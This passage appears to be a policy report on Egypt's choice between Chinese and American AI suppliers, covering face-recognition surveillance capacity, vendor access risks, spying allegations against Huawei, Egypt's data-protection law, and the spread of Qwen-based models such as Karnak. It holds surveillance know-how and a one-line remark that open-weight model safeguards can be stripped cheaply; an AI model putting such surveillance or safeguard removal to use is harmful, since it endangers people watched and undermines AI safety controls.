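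or 14 petaflops. The 600 inference chips would deliver about 50 petaflops at 20 per cent utilisation if Egypt took the newer model. Matching is lighter still. With 512 numbers per face at two bytes each, templates for all 117 million Egyptians would take up 120 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of two Ascend 950DTs. At the same utilisation, those two chips could search the entire population about 1,400 times a second.

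Accuracy is a bigger problem. If the system wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons, each passer-by will be wrongly matched to about 117 people in the database. Police can reduce the errors by searching a short watch list. At the same error rate, though, a list of 10,000 names would still produce 10,000 false alarms a day if a million people passed the cameras, and poor light or a bad camera angle would add more. Such a system is therefore better at following someone the police already have in mind than at naming every stranger in a crowd.

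### Who can get inside the system

A company that only sells chips does not necessarily see any of this data. The engineers who build the system have much more access, because they normally hold administrator rights until they hand it over, and a maintenance company may keep those rights for years. An administrator can copy footage, add a name to the watch list or delete the record of doing so. Encrypting the disks does not prevent this, because the computers must decrypt footage before analysing it.

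iFlytek, as the applications company, may need the most sensitive material. It would want sample footage to adapt its models to Egyptian streets and real photos to test face matching. Anyone who supplies software updates can also change what the system does after it is installed.

theCUBE Research describes the Chinese bid as a system that Huawei and iFlytek would operate themselves. Other accounts don't say who would run it. If the vendors did, their staff would have continuous access to whatever Egypt connected, including the population database. An American cloud company running the same service would have the same access.

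### Did Huawei spy on the African Union?

The best-known accusation concerns the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which China paid for and which opened in 2012. In January 2018 *Le Monde* reported that African Union technicians had discovered a year earlier that the building's computers were regularly copying data to servers in Shanghai. The newspaper relied on anonymous African Union sources, according to DW's *China calls AU spying report 'preposterous'* (2018). CCDCOE's *African Union headquarters hack (2018)*, a summary by a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, adds that the traffic peaked between midnight and 2 a.m. and that technicians found microphones hidden in desks and walls.

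China's envoy called the report "preposterous and absurd", and the African Union also denied it. Nobody has published the technical evidence. However, the details are specific, and the African Union replaced its servers, which it would be very unlikely to do over a harmless fault.

Huawei supplied most of the computer systems in the African Union headquarters, according to New America's *What's the Deal with Huawei and This African Union Headquarters Hack?* (2019). This is a reason to suspect the company, but it does not show that Huawei sent the data or knew about the transfers. Another contractor or an outside hacker could have used the same machines. The copying apparently went on for five years before anyone looked at the network traffic, which is the most useful detail for a buyer.

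### What happened in Uganda and Zambia

The evidence that Huawei staff helped governments spy on their own citizens is stronger. Parkinson, Bariyo and Chin (2019) reported it in *The Wall Street Journal*, using police documents and interviews with more than a dozen security officials. In Uganda, a police unit had spent days trying to break into the WhatsApp messages of Bobi Wine, a singer and opposition politician. Officers said Huawei technicians working in their offices got in within two days. The police then stopped his planned rally and arrested him and dozens of supporters. In Zambia, officials said two Huawei experts had located a group of opposition bloggers for the police.

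Huawei and the governments of Uganda and Zambia denied the spying allegations, according to South China Morning Post's *Huawei denies helping governments of Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents*. Zambia's denial is hard to believe because, four months before the article appeared, the ruling party boasted on Facebook that officers working with "Chinese experts at Huawei" had tracked the bloggers down, and its spokesman confirmed this to the reporters. The Ugandan case relies more on unnamed officers, although the engineers' names appear in internal police documents.

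The same investigation found no evidence of spying for Beijing, or that Huawei's executives in China had known of or approved the work. It also found nothing particular to Huawei's network technology that made the hacking possible. The technicians used spyware modelled on an Israeli product. These cases are evidence that a supplier's engineers can take part in police operations, and a buyer could ask engineers from another country for the same help.

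Uganda also wanted this ability before Huawei provided it. Ahead of the 2016 election, officials installed spyware from an Anglo-German company on hotel Wi-Fi networks to reach the phones of politicians and journalists. Steven Feldstein, a researcher on digital surveillance, thought the findings suggested that Chinese companies were pushing a surveillance agenda rather than just making money. His view has some support, since a Chinese diplomat accompanied Ugandan police to Beijing and Shenzhen, where Huawei executives recommended that they study a camera system in Algeria. But Uganda's president had asked for the help, and a company trying to close a $126 million sale would probably have done the same.

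### China's intelligence law

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. Huawei has cited a Chinese law firm's opinion that the law does not oblige it to put back doors in its products. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said in 2019 that no government had ever asked him or the company for improper information.

How far the law applies abroad is debatable, but a Chinese company that received a secret demand could not challenge it in an independent court. The law therefore gives Egypt a good reason to keep Huawei's staff away from sensitive data, though it does not show that they have passed any on.

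### What camera systems have changed

Chinese companies sell most of Africa's public camera systems. In March 2026 researchers at the Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre, published a study of 11 African countries, including Egypt, that had together spent at least $2 billion on these systems. IPS's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026) reports that the researchers found no compelling evidence that terrorism or serious crime had fallen. In Mozambique, the authorities had put cameras where the political opposition was concentrated.

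The study found no drop in crime, which counts against the sales pitch, but this may partly reflect how little these governments publish. The study also cannot show what would have happened if they had bought American cameras. *Export of Digital Surveillance Technologies From China to Developing Countries*, a review of earlier research, notes that sales figures do not show how a government uses a system.

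DFRLab's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023) lists availability, affordability and the hope of dealing with local security threats as governments' own reasons for buying Chinese systems. But according to the Institute of Development Studies' *African nations spending $1bn a year on harmful surveillance of citizens* (2023), American and British companies dominate social media monitoring in Africa, while Germany, Italy and Israel are the main exporters of phone-hacking software.

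### What Washington could read or switch off

The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American investigators obtain orders for data that a company under US jurisdiction controls, even if the data is stored abroad. Microsoft would be subject to such orders if it ran a cloud for Egypt in Cairo, but Nvidia would have no data to hand over if it had only sold the chips. American intelligence agencies have also used Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants.

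American companies can contest orders for data in court, a real difference from China. Microsoft spent years fighting one for emails stored in Ireland. But the company decides whether to fight, and Egypt might never learn of the order. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that US authorities would never obtain French data without France's consent, although he said it had not happened.

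American agencies have also spied without a supplier's cooperation. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe National Security Agency staff intercepting network equipment on its way to customers and installing surveillance implants in it. Buyers who would inspect Huawei's servers on arrival because of the African Union story therefore have reason to inspect American servers too.

The US government has more ways than China's to interrupt an American system. Refusing an export licence would not stop installed chips from working, but a cloud company can end a service immediately. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for an Israeli military unit, after *The Guardian* reported that the unit had used Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Rights groups had wanted Microsoft to do this, but an interior ministry might see it as a reason to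 prefer a supplier that doesn't ask how its systems are used.

Updates from either supplier create a risk. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible back doors in one of its chips, and Nvidia said its chips had none. Few buyers of Nvidia or Huawei chips could check such a claim themselves.

### Honeywell's cameras in the new capital

In 2019 the American company Honeywell agreed to supply the security system for Egypt's New Administrative Capital. Global Construction Review gave the contract's reported value as $31 million and noted that the senior American diplomat in Cairo attended the signing. In its announcement, published by Zawya as *Honeywell to deploy world class public safety and security infrastructure*, Honeywell promised a "holistic city view" from more than 6,000 cameras, with software to monitor crowds. Huawei and iFlytek offered Egypt much the same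 thing.

The Interior Ministry is to manage the security command centre, according to Marzouk and Podstawa. The government quarter is to get 15,000 of the 28,000 cameras now planned. A company 49 per cent owned by the French group Thales won the contract for lampposts fitted with cameras, so the project is not purely American.

Marzouk and Podstawa also say the system will include live face recognition. This is less certain, because in the statement quoted in Context's *CCTV cameras will watch over Egyptians in new high-tech capital*, Honeywell mentions spotting "suspicious people or objects" but does not say how. It is also not publicly known whether the cameras are linked to the national population database. If they are not, Huawei and iFlytek offered something more intrusive. Even so, Honeywell's contract makes it hard to argue that American companies or diplomats would refuse to help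 the Egyptian police watch a city.

### Would an American licence limit surveillance?

In October 2020 the Commerce Department said it would consider human rights when reviewing most export licence applications. It could license Nvidia chips for Egypt on the condition that Egypt not use them to match faces against the population database.

No such condition for Egypt is publicly known. theCUBE Research writes that neither bidder imposes restrictions on use, but no American terms are public. The published conditions for the Gulf mainly concern China rather than surveillance. Washington would probably be no stricter with Egypt while it was trying to beat Huawei.

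A limit would also be hard to enforce, because the same chip can translate documents and match faces. A cloud company operating the system could check compliance more easily than a visiting inspector could, but this would give the company more access to the data.

### Egypt's privacy law and the police

Egypt passed its Personal Data Protection Law in 2020, but the communications minister issued the detailed regulations only on 1 November 2025, according to Nour's *From policy to practice*. Organisations then had a year to comply. The *‘Wasl’ Newsletter* (2026) from Masaar, an Egyptian digital rights group, reports that this grace period ended on 1 November 2026. Masaar found that the law, the regulations and the data protection centre's guidance give different deadlines for the centre to decide on a licence.

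The law is fairly strict as written. *Law No. 151 of 2020*, in Andersen's English translation (2026), classes biometric data as sensitive, so an organisation needs a licence, and usually the person's written consent, to process it. Sending personal data abroad also requires a licence, and the destination must normally protect data at least as well as Egypt does. According to Veto, the centre also licenses cameras in public places.

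But Article 3 excludes personal data held by national security authorities, which the law defines as the presidency, the defence and interior ministries, the General Intelligence Service and the Administrative Control Authority. These authorities can also exclude other data "for other considerations" that they determine themselves. The Interior Ministry runs the civil registry, so the population database and the police cameras both appear to fall outside the law. The ministry's assistant for permits and benefits in the earlier example would probably fall inside it, although a ministry might try to use another clause that exempts data processed "pursuant to a legal provision".

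The law is less clear about contractors. If iFlytek handled footage for the police, the footage might count as data held by the Interior Ministry, in which case the rules on consent and foreign transfers would not protect the people filmed. Egypt could settle this in the contract, whatever the law says.

Masaar (2021) argued that the law should have exempted some types of information rather than whole institutions, and called the exemption a violation of the rule of law. Marzouk and Podstawa report that a 2017 law also lets police view and copy recordings from public cameras without a judge's supervision, and that a 2019 law requires shops to install cameras.

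Marwa Fatafta of the rights group Access Now told Context that cameras across the new capital give the authorities "an unparalleled ability to police public spaces" and suppress protest. Tony Roberts, an editor of the 11-country study, said that supplying such technology to Egypt was "impossible to defend morally", because the state jails and tortures journalists and opposition figures and uses surveillance information against them. Officials say the cameras are for fighting crime and that Egyptian law will protect the data, but the Article 3 exemption makes the claim about data protection unconvincing.

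There is less evidence about face recognition itself. The Egyptian journalist Hossam el-Hamalawy, a critic of the government, writes in his newsletter 3arabawy that there is no conclusive public evidence that Egypt has used it directly for political repression. That could be because the police have not used it this way, or because Egyptian courts and newspapers have little power to find out.

### Terms to demand from any supplier

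Most of the terms below come from theCUBE Research's analysis of the Egyptian tender. Its author sells assessments of this kind, but the terms are ordinary security practice. Brazil's tender contains a similar rule on updates.

| Contract term | What it would prevent | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| An Egyptian body holds the encryption keys | The supplier, or a foreign court ordering it, reading stored data and backups | Data is readable while the system is analysing it |
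| Egyptian staff hold the administrator accounts, and the supplier gets temporary, supervised access | Foreign engineers copying footage or changing watch lists on their own | Egypt needs enough trained staff |
| A separate system, which the supplier cannot alter, logs every login and search | An intruder or employee erasing the evidence | Somebody has to read the logs |
| Egyptian engineers test updates and install them without a remote connection | The supplier changing or disabling the system from abroad | Well-hidden malicious code, and slower security fixes |
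| No data leaves Egypt without written approval | The supplier taking footage or photos home to improve its models | Egypt must monitor the network to catch violations |
| The contract fixes the price and procedure for leaving, and Egypt owns its data and adapted models | The supplier holding data back or naming its own price later | Egypt would still have to replace Ascend hardware if it moved to Nvidia |

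Exit rights need particular care with face recognition because a template made by one company's model does not work with another's. Egypt would have to keep the original photos and convert them all again when it changed supplier. Converting 117 million photos is manageable with a few hundred AI chips, but only if the contract gives Egypt the originals in a standard format.

Administrator access is probably the most valuable item in the table, because without it Egypt could hardly enforce the others. It would also be the hardest to obtain from Huawei on a first foreign project, since few Egyptian engineers know CANN. Egypt could require Huawei to train a local team before the system went live, even if that delayed the 12-month timetable.

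These terms all protect the Egyptian state from its supplier, but they would do little for the man at the junction. If the police had their own keys and administrators, fewer outsiders could notice abuse. The 11-country study recommends laws that define what cameras may be used for, a judge's permission for some kinds of monitoring, and independent oversight, according to Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks*. If the law gave an outside body access to the search logs, that body could use them to find officers who had tracked a journalist or an ex-wife.

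A government can also refuse the surveillance applications. Malawi was the only one of the five countries in the institute's 2023 study to turn down a Chinese camera package. Egypt could at least leave the population database unconnected.

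## Do Chinese AI models spread on American chips?

Chinese AI models already spread on American chips. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). MENA Startup Digest's *Egypt Eyes Microsoft Azure to Power its National Arabic AI Model, Karnak* reports that Egypt is considering running Karnak, its national language model, on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Karnak is built on Qwen, so Egypt could buy American chips and still use AI based on a Chinese model.

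### What Karnak is made of

The communications ministry's Applied Innovation Center developed the Karnak language model and began a public trial of a chatbot based on it in August 2026. The ministry says its engineers enhanced global open-source models and retrained them on Egyptian and Arab material, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Egypt Launches Karnak Chat, an Arabic AI Assistant Built on Local LLM*. The centre's technical description, *Karnak*, identifies the base model as Qwen3-30B-A3B.

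The engineers added layers to this model, increasing it from 30 billion parameters to about 40 billion. They also adapted its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, for Arabic. A tokenizer designed mainly for other languages breaks Arabic words into many fragments, so the model takes more steps to write the same sentence. The engineers then trained the enlarged model on more text, and finally on examples of instructions and good answers. Applied Innovation Center's *Karnak-6B-v1.0* describes the smaller Karnak, which also starts from a Qwen model.

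The chips the centre used for training are not publicly known, but they were probably Nvidia's, since so few Ascend chips have left China. The finished model can run on either make. At 16 bits per parameter it takes up about 82 gigabytes, so it fits easily on one Nvidia B300 and only just on one Ascend 950DT.

The American AI Exports Program's ban on Chinese open-weight models might also cover models derived from them, such as Egypt's Karnak. If it does, Egypt could not build an American package around Karnak.

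Developers in the Gulf states have trained some models from scratch and built others from American or Chinese ones. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute trained its early Falcon models from scratch on Nvidia chips rented from Amazon. G42 and its partners trained the first Jais model, for Arabic and English, on a supercomputer from the American chip company Cerebras. Some versions of Saudi Arabia's ALLaM started from Llama 2, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. K2 Think, a reasoning model that an Abu Dhabi university released with G42 in 2025, was a version of the Chinese model Qwen running on Cerebras chips. G42 had removed its Chinese hardware by then, but American pressure evidently had not stopped it from working with Chinese models.

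### Why chip controls do not reach a file

US chip controls apply to the sale, shipment and large-scale rental of processors. A company in Cairo that lawfully has Nvidia chips can run any model on them unless its licence forbids it, and no publicly known licence condition bars Chinese models.

Users download the model separately. Alibaba publishes the weights on sites such as Hugging Face, which is American, but US export rules generally exclude software and information that anyone can obtain freely. Even the abandoned diffusion rule covered only closed weights. If Washington ordered American sites to remove Chinese models, users could still get them from Chinese sites or from each other.

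The Entity List does not stop Chinese models from spreading either. The Chinese developer Zhipu is on it, yet still publishes powerful models for anyone to download. The Trump administration considered listing DeepSeek too, but held back to avoid raising tensions with China, according to *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026).

Chip controls can still slow the training of future Chinese models, but so far the effect has been limited. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, finds that Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier despite their shortage of computing power, partly because they share their work openly.

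### How many people use Chinese models?

Estimates of Chinese models' share range from a hundredth of a per cent to more than half, mostly because they count different things.

*U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, covers the most countries of any study. It uses estimates of visits from 135 countries to American and Chinese chatbot websites. The Chinese share of visits rose from 3 to 13 per cent in the two months after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, then fell to about 6 per cent by August. Some of the largest increases were in Russia and in countries in the Middle East, Africa and South America. In Yemen, the share rose from 5.1 per cent in 2024 to 35.3 per cent in 2025.

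These figures leave out phone apps, software that calls a model directly and downloaded models. Someone who asks Karnak a question never visits Alibaba's website, so the study probably understates Chinese models' share. In more recent web data, reported in The Decoder's *ChatGPT still leads the chatbot market but its dominance is slipping*, DeepSeek alone had 3.2 per cent of the world's chatbot traffic in February 2026.

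Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek use was two to four times higher in Africa than in other regions. Cloud Wars reads the accompanying map as showing that DeepSeek has a market share of 11 to 20 per cent across large parts of the continent. Microsoft, which competes with DeepSeek, bases its estimates on anonymous data from its own products, adjusted for device access and phone use (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The adjustment matters most where people mainly go online by phone, as in much of Africa, so the African estimates are probably among the less reliable.

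Microsoft estimates that 14.1 per cent of working-age people in the Global South used AI in late 2025. At that rate, a market share of 11 to 20 per cent would amount to only 1.5 to 3 per cent of working-age people.

Voronoi cites Statcounter figures for Africa that seem to contradict Microsoft's: 0.01 per cent for DeepSeek in February 2026, against 79.2 per cent for ChatGPT. Statcounter's *ChatGPT falls to all-time low* (2026) explains that the company measures referrals, meaning clicks from a chatbot to another website. The figures therefore exclude a student who reads DeepSeek's answer without clicking a link.

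Software developers use Chinese models much more than the public does. Ermut, in *LLM Market Share*, puts their share of developer use at 51 per cent in November 2025, when they received about 7 per cent of web visits. The developer figure comes from one platform and covers the whole world, so it may not hold for Africa or the Middle East. Luong counts more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face, but this count doesn't separate student experiments from national systems. The larger Karnak model had about 4,500 downloads on the Applied Innovation Center's page at one count, but this doesn't show how many Egyptians use it.

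Judging by these figures, most people in the region who use a chatbot choose an American one, though DeepSeek is well established in some poorer or more isolated countries. Chinese models probably matter more in products whose users never see the model's name.

### Why buyers choose them

Price matters most to developers. In July 2025, according to Wang and Siler-Evans, DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million tokens that its R1 model read and $2.19 per million that it wrote. OpenAI charged $2 and $8 for GPT-4.1. If a ministry's AI assistant answered 10 million questions a month, reading 500 tokens and writing 500 for each, the monthly bill would be about $13,700 with DeepSeek and $50,000 with OpenAI. A ministry that downloaded R1's weights and ran the model on its own chips would not pay either company's fees.

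Ordinary users rarely face this choice, because about 98 per cent of ChatGPT's users pay nothing. Wang and Siler-Evans also examined diplomacy and language support, where Chinese developers had largely caught up. They concluded that neither these factors nor price explained the pattern of use well. They think quality was the main obstacle to the use of Chinese models until R1 came close enough to the American ones.

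Availability probably explains some of the rest. OpenAI and other American companies do not offer their services in countries such as Iran and Cuba. In many places where DeepSeek is popular, it is also the default chatbot on phones from Huawei and other Chinese makers, according to ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek’s AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026). Microsoft adds that Huawei promoted DeepSeek in Africa through partnerships and telecoms services. So Huawei has helped spread Chinese AI in Africa without exporting many Ascend chips there.

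For a project like Karnak, the decisive advantage is that engineers can change the model. They could not have added layers to OpenAI's or Google's best models, because the companies do not release their weights. Coinlive's *China Surges Ahead In AI Race With DeepSeek* reports that Bright Simons, an analyst at the Ghanaian think tank IMANI, says Africans who cannot afford expensive products have to choose between Llama and Chinese models.

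### Washington's warnings

In April 2026 the State Department sent a cable telling its diplomats to warn other governments about Chinese models, according to Satter (2026), who saw it for Reuters. The department accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of stealing American technology through distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. DeepSeek has said that it trained its V3 model on ordinary web data and did not intentionally use material generated by OpenAI, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*.

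*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. One of the six is Alibaba, which developed Karnak's base model. No American objection to Karnak is publicly known.

The government went further at home in October, when it ordered 102 federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they had, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026). Associated Press' *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026) reports that the order also covers other companies' products developed with DeepSeek. If Washington took the same approach to Qwen abroad, it would have to treat Karnak as a Chinese model.

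Some American companies use Chinese AI models. On 20 November the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation of Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reported for The Record that the companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. Airbnb's assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day, and DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer.

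The chairmen (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) compare this with the spread of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace. They warn that a model is harder to trace than network equipment because it can pass from product to product under new names. They also point out that anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. This is also true of American open-weight models. Three companies are too few to show how common the practice is, but their use of Qwen and similar models makes it awkward for American diplomats to tell Egypt that such models are too dangerous.

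The chairmen concede that no American open-weight model offers the same combination of price and performance, and they want a national effort to build one that does. *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) similarly calls for American companies to adopt permissive licences. Some American open-weight models are already on sale in Africa, including Nvidia's Nemotron, which Cassava offers on its own chips.

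### Chips or models?

One view is that chips matter more than models because chips are scarce and commit the buyer for about five years, the life of a cluster. A model can be copied for free and is much easier to replace.

Karnak shows how much easier. Its Qwen base uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, so the enlarged model probably uses about 4 billion. If the centre started again from an American model of similar design and trained it on 100 billion tokens, an assumed figure, it would need

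6 × (4 × 10⁹) × 10¹¹ = 2.4 × 10²¹ operations.

One server with eight B300s could do this in about eight days at 20 per cent utilisation. Preparing the data and testing the result would take longer. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system would take it six months, still far less than the life of a cluster.

The other view is that models matter more because they shape what people read and what developers build. Chinese rules require public AI services to respect the Communist Party's political limits, and Chinese models often avoid subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings. Retraining on Arabic text might not remove this avoidance, and a citizen using Karnak Chat would have no obvious reason to suspect it. Luong describes a loop in which wide use of Chinese models leads to improvements that attract more users. JPMorgan Chase sees China as betting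 on wide adoption and the United States as betting on having the most capable systems.

theCUBE Research argues that a country that owns its model and rents its computing is more sovereign than one with its own data centre and somebody else's model. Egypt's position with Karnak is fairly strong by that standard. It has the weights, and the open-source licence lets it keep using them whatever Alibaba does next. But the centre still needs a new base model every year or two if Karnak is to keep up. According to the House committees, some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

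For the government tender, the first view is more convincing, because Egypt could change models during the life of the cluster but not easily replace the chips. The second is stronger for the commercial data centres planned around Cairo, whose customers will choose their own models. Washington can decide whether those data centres get Nvidia chips, but it can influence which models they run only by offering a better one than Qwen. That might work fairly quickly, since the ease of switching that lets Chinese models spread would also let Egypt's engineers leave them.
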